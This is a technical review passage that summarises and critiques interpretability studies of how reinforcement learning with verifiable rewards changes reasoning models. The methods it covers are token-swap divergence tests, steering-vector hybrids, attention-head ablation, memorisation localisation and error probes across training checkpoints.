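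Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction or vector, to its activations while it writes. If a direction corresponds to checking, adding it should make the model check its work more often.

### Comparing the two models token by token

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took answers that RL-trained models had written to AIME problems and ran the same text through the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. At each position, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. With natural logarithms, this measure ranges from 0 to about 0.69. They called a divergence high if it was above 0.10, which is about the divergence when training raises one of two possible tokens from 50% to 90%.

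The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. Even where the divergence was high, the RL-trained model's preferred token was among the starting model's top three over 80% of the time.

Part of this agreement comes from how they sampled. They kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, and compared the two models on what remained. If a token rises from 72% to 99%, it is the only one kept in both models, so the measured divergence is zero. They found similar sparsity when they estimated the full distributions, so this cutoff does not explain the whole pattern.

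To test whether the few differences matter, they had one model generate the text and replaced its token with the other model's choice wherever the divergence passed a threshold. The table shows results for AIME 2024, excluding swaps that produced the same token.

| Main model | Tokens swapped in from | Swaps per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
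| SimpleRL | Starting model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Starting model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Starting model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The main weakness is that the method partly guarantees this outcome. When the starting model is the main writer, every token comes either from the RL-trained model or from a position where the two models nearly agree, so the finished text has to resemble the RL-trained model's. Meng and colleagues prove a version of this themselves. If the swapping rule uses a related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with threshold $\varepsilon$, then

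$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{mixed}} \,\|\, P_{\text{RL}}) \le \varepsilon \, E[N_0],$$

where $N_0$ is the number of positions without a swap. Two unrelated models would also pass the test if the threshold were low enough, so the informative result is how few swaps were necessary. The RL-trained model also has to read the text at every position to decide where to step in, which is a lot more help than 38 hints chosen in advance.

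In a variant of the experiment that avoids much of this problem, the researchers capped the number of swaps and then let the starting model finish alone. Accuracy rose gradually as the cap increased, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. The method doesn't guarantee this result, so it is good evidence that individual word choices can redirect a whole solution.

The token counts don't establish Meng and colleagues' conclusion that RLVR steers the model towards solutions it could already reach. At about 5% of DAPO's high-divergence positions, the starting model gave DAPO's preferred token a probability below 1%. If the same share applied to the 280 swaps, an answer would contain 14 such tokens, and the starting model would choose all 14 less than once in $10^{28}$ attempts. It might still reach the same solution with different wording, but only repeated sampling can show whether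 it does.

The swaps also don't reveal which skill improved. Most of the replaced tokens were plausible alternatives that a human reader might consider interchangeable. A training experiment didn't distinguish these tokens from others either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.5% over three contests after ordinary DAPO training. The average rose to 45.1% when training gave more weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most, and to 44.9% when it gave more weight to those changing least.

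### Steering the starting model

Single tokens are too small to count as reasoning behaviours. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, worked with larger units and tested whether a starting model can already perform the behaviours that its trained version uses. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Average the trained model's activations over each sentence of its traces, and sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories with a small neural network. A language model then names the categories.
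2. Run the trained model's traces through the starting model. At positions where the two disagree about the next token, learn one vector per category that pushes the starting model towards the trained model's choice.
3. Let the starting model write. Wherever the two models disagree, use the trained model's activations to pick a category and add its vector to the starting model.

They call the result a hybrid model and measure how much of the difference in accuracy it makes up:

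$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{starting model}}{\text{trained model} - \text{starting model}}.$$

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent. The ORZ models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, R1-Distill had only fine-tuning, and QwQ had fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | Starting model | Hybrid | Trained model's score | Gap recovered |
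|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95.3 |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7 |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

Across three test sets, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches their results only with QwQ included, and the four distilled models alone average about 8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's traces adds new ones.

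Their controls show that the choice of vector matters. For ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on school arithmetic and MATH-500. Vectors from randomly chosen categories recovered 20% to 28%, and random directions of the same size made the models worse. The ORZ hybrids steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, so the vectors are unlikely to have supplied the answers.

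The average recovery was 76%, but it differed between small and large models. On the two sets of competition problems, the hybrids for the 7B and 32B models recovered only about half of the gap. Some of this recovery may have little to do with reasoning. The 32B starting model scored 69.5% on school arithmetic, slightly below the 7B model's 71.5%, which suggests that it failed many easy questions for other reasons, such as not finishing its answers properly. A vector that fixed this would raise the score without adding any planning or checking.

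The method's main weakness is that the hybrid relies heavily on the trained model, which runs alongside it and determines where to steer and which vector to use. The vectors are also trained on that model's word choices, so they may add part of a behaviour as well as activate it. If they do, a successful hybrid does not prove that the starting model already had the behaviour. Low recovery is also ambiguous. The 32B distilled model's hybrid steered about 23% of tokens, twice as many as ORZ-32B's, and a few vectors may be too crude to reproduce such a widespread change. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of finding vectors may be to blame for the low recovery.

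### Disabling attention heads

Steering tests whether adding to a model's activations is enough to produce a gain. Ablation switches off part of the trained model and measures what the model loses, to test whether that part is necessary.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, estimated how strongly each connection between a model's components affects its output and kept the strongest connections as a circuit. They called an attention head emergent if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's. They then set the output of about 5 to 10 emergent heads to zero and tested the model again.

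Ablating the heads in the 1.5B version of R1-Distill lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 26.6% (one problem out of 30) and on AIME 2025 from 26.6% to 16.6% (three problems). In the 7B version, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. These changes are too small and inconsistent to establish what the heads do. Both models are also distilled, so the ablation doesn't test reinforcement learning.

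Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and mapped its circuits every 100 steps. New attention heads appeared in the circuits and disappeared as the reward fluctuated, and few remained at the end, whereas fine-tuning steadily added heads that mostly stayed. To see what the GRPO heads do, the researchers strengthened or weakened them in the starting model. Multiplying the output of one group by 1.3 raised the score on MATH from 56% to 60%. Halving it raised the score to 63%, though accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%. Because the MATH score rose in both cases, the test does not establish what these heads contribute to it.

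The method's main weakness is its definition of an emergent head. A head can enter the circuit because its score rises from just below the cut-off to just above it, without really changing what it does. Disabling a head can also cause damage unrelated to reasoning. When the researchers disabled heads that the 1.5B distilled model used for trivia questions, the model scored zero on all four test sets.

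### Locating memorised answers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* uses a related method to look for memorisation instead of reasoning. It examines a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. When they restored the MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 to their values before this training, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on leaked MATH-500 questions and from 88% to 72% on leaked Minerva questions. It stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, a newer set that they consider free of leaks.

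The contrast with LiveMathBench is reasonable evidence that these layers matter more for problems the model may have memorised. But the definition of a leaked question is poor. The starting model should fail all of these questions, yet it scored 78% on the MATH-500 ones in this experiment, so it must sometimes get many of them right, depending on chance or the test settings. The questions were also chosen because the trained model solved them, so almost any disturbance to that model is likely to lower its accuracy on them. The partial-prompt audit would be a better way to choose questions because it does not depend on how training changed the answers.

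In a more selective test, the researchers weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a probe there detected signs of the shortcut. Among 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, the probe responded to 79, and 19 answers became wrong again. It never responded to the AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench questions. By this test, about 15% of the newly correct answers depended on the shortcut. The other 109 may depend on memory stored elsewhere or on something other than memory. Since the model was trained with spurious rewards, the result also doesn't show how much ordinary RLVR relies on memorised answers.

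### Probing for errors during training

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict one piece of information, such as whether a calculation contains an error. Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random example with an error a higher score than a random example without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

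In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) used probes to follow OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of RLVR, from step 200 to step 2,600. For school arithmetic problems that the model had solved, they put an error into an early step of the solution and let the model write the rest. The error added 3 to a number, swapped an operation or changed the scale of a result. At each checkpoint, they measured how well a probe could distinguish the altered solutions from the originals. Their main measurement was in layer 11, at a number in the step that depended on the altered step.

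For the first kind of error, the probe scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints. The spread was smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, and there was no clear trend. Scores for the other two kinds were equally flat. To check the method, Bangera and Gupta trained another probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones using unaltered solutions. It scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the intermediate steps. They conclude that RLVR changes the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

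The conclusion goes further than the measurements, which show only that little changed between steps 200 and 2,600. The study has no checkpoint from before training, so it would miss anything that changed in the first 200 steps. Such early changes are plausible, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B began writing much more code within the first 15 steps of Shao and colleagues' training.

There was also little improvement to explain. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over the period, which might need only a small internal change. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which Bangera and Gupta take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But that rise, from 121 to 124 of 128 problems, is too small to establish a change in coverage, and if it were real, it would suggest that training had added solutions.

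The check with early and late checkpoints shows that the method can detect a change at the answer token, but not that it would detect an improvement in how the model represents errors. To test that, the researchers could train a copy of the model to recognise errors and see whether the probe's score rises. In some places the score could not rise, such as at the altered step itself, where the probe already scored 1.00 because the wrong number was in the text.

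A probe's score can also stay constant while the representation changes. If researchers fit a new probe at every checkpoint, each one will still find the information even if it has moved to a different direction in the activations. Bangera and Gupta suggest that a probe trained on the starting model should keep working throughout RLVR. They could test this by training a probe at step 200 and using it, unchanged, at step 2,600.

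### When a model does not use what a probe can read

Activations contain a lot of information that has no effect on the answer. If a problem is about apples, a probe can probably detect that from the activations many steps later, although the arithmetic would be the same for pears. A probe uses whatever helps it classify the examples, whether or not later layers use it.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes several attempts to put such a signal to use. After Qwen2.5-3B had written a full solution, a probe could predict whether the answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. The researchers then tried to improve the answers in four ways:

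- Steering the model away from the direction associated with errors raised accuracy by 3 points at best, and lowered it by 6 at the strongest setting.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%. Asking only when the answer really was wrong raised it to 61%.
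- Replacing the model's activations with ones from a correct solution lowered accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two lowered it to zero.

They conclude that the signal indicates an error but doesn't influence what the model does next. The failure to choose the best solution may have a simpler explanation. A probe can predict many wrong answers just by recognising hard problems, but that doesn't help it choose between 12 solutions to the same problem. On 18 problems with both correct and wrong solutions, the wrong ones got higher error scores, but the two groups overlapped a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probe would give a wrong solution a higher error score than a correct one only about 65% of the time.

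The last result is also weak evidence. Activations from a different solution may not fit the text the model has already written, so they can disrupt the model regardless of what they represent. The steering result supports the conclusion better, but it rules out only one direction at a few strengths. The paper also describes one of its models as RL-trained, but that model is R1-Distill, so the experiments don't show what reinforcement learning does to the signal.

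A model can encode information without using it, so an unchanged probe score does not show that the model's behaviour stayed the same. Suppose a probe detects inserted errors equally well before and after RLVR, but the model repairs 10% of them before training and 40% after. Training would then have changed how the model responds to errors without making them easier for the probe to detect. Bangera and Gupta already recorded whether the model repaired each inserted error or carried it through to the answer, so they could compare repair rates across checkpoints without running the model again.

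A tester could combine the probe with the error-insertion test by removing the error signal from each model's activations while the model continues from an inserted error. If the RL-trained model's repair rate fell from 40% to 12% and the starting model's stayed near 10%, training would probably have taught the model to use a signal it already had. If neither rate changed, the improvement would probably depend on something the probe did not measure. The tester should also repeat the test with a random direction of the same size removed instead, because any disturbance to the activations might lower the repair rate.
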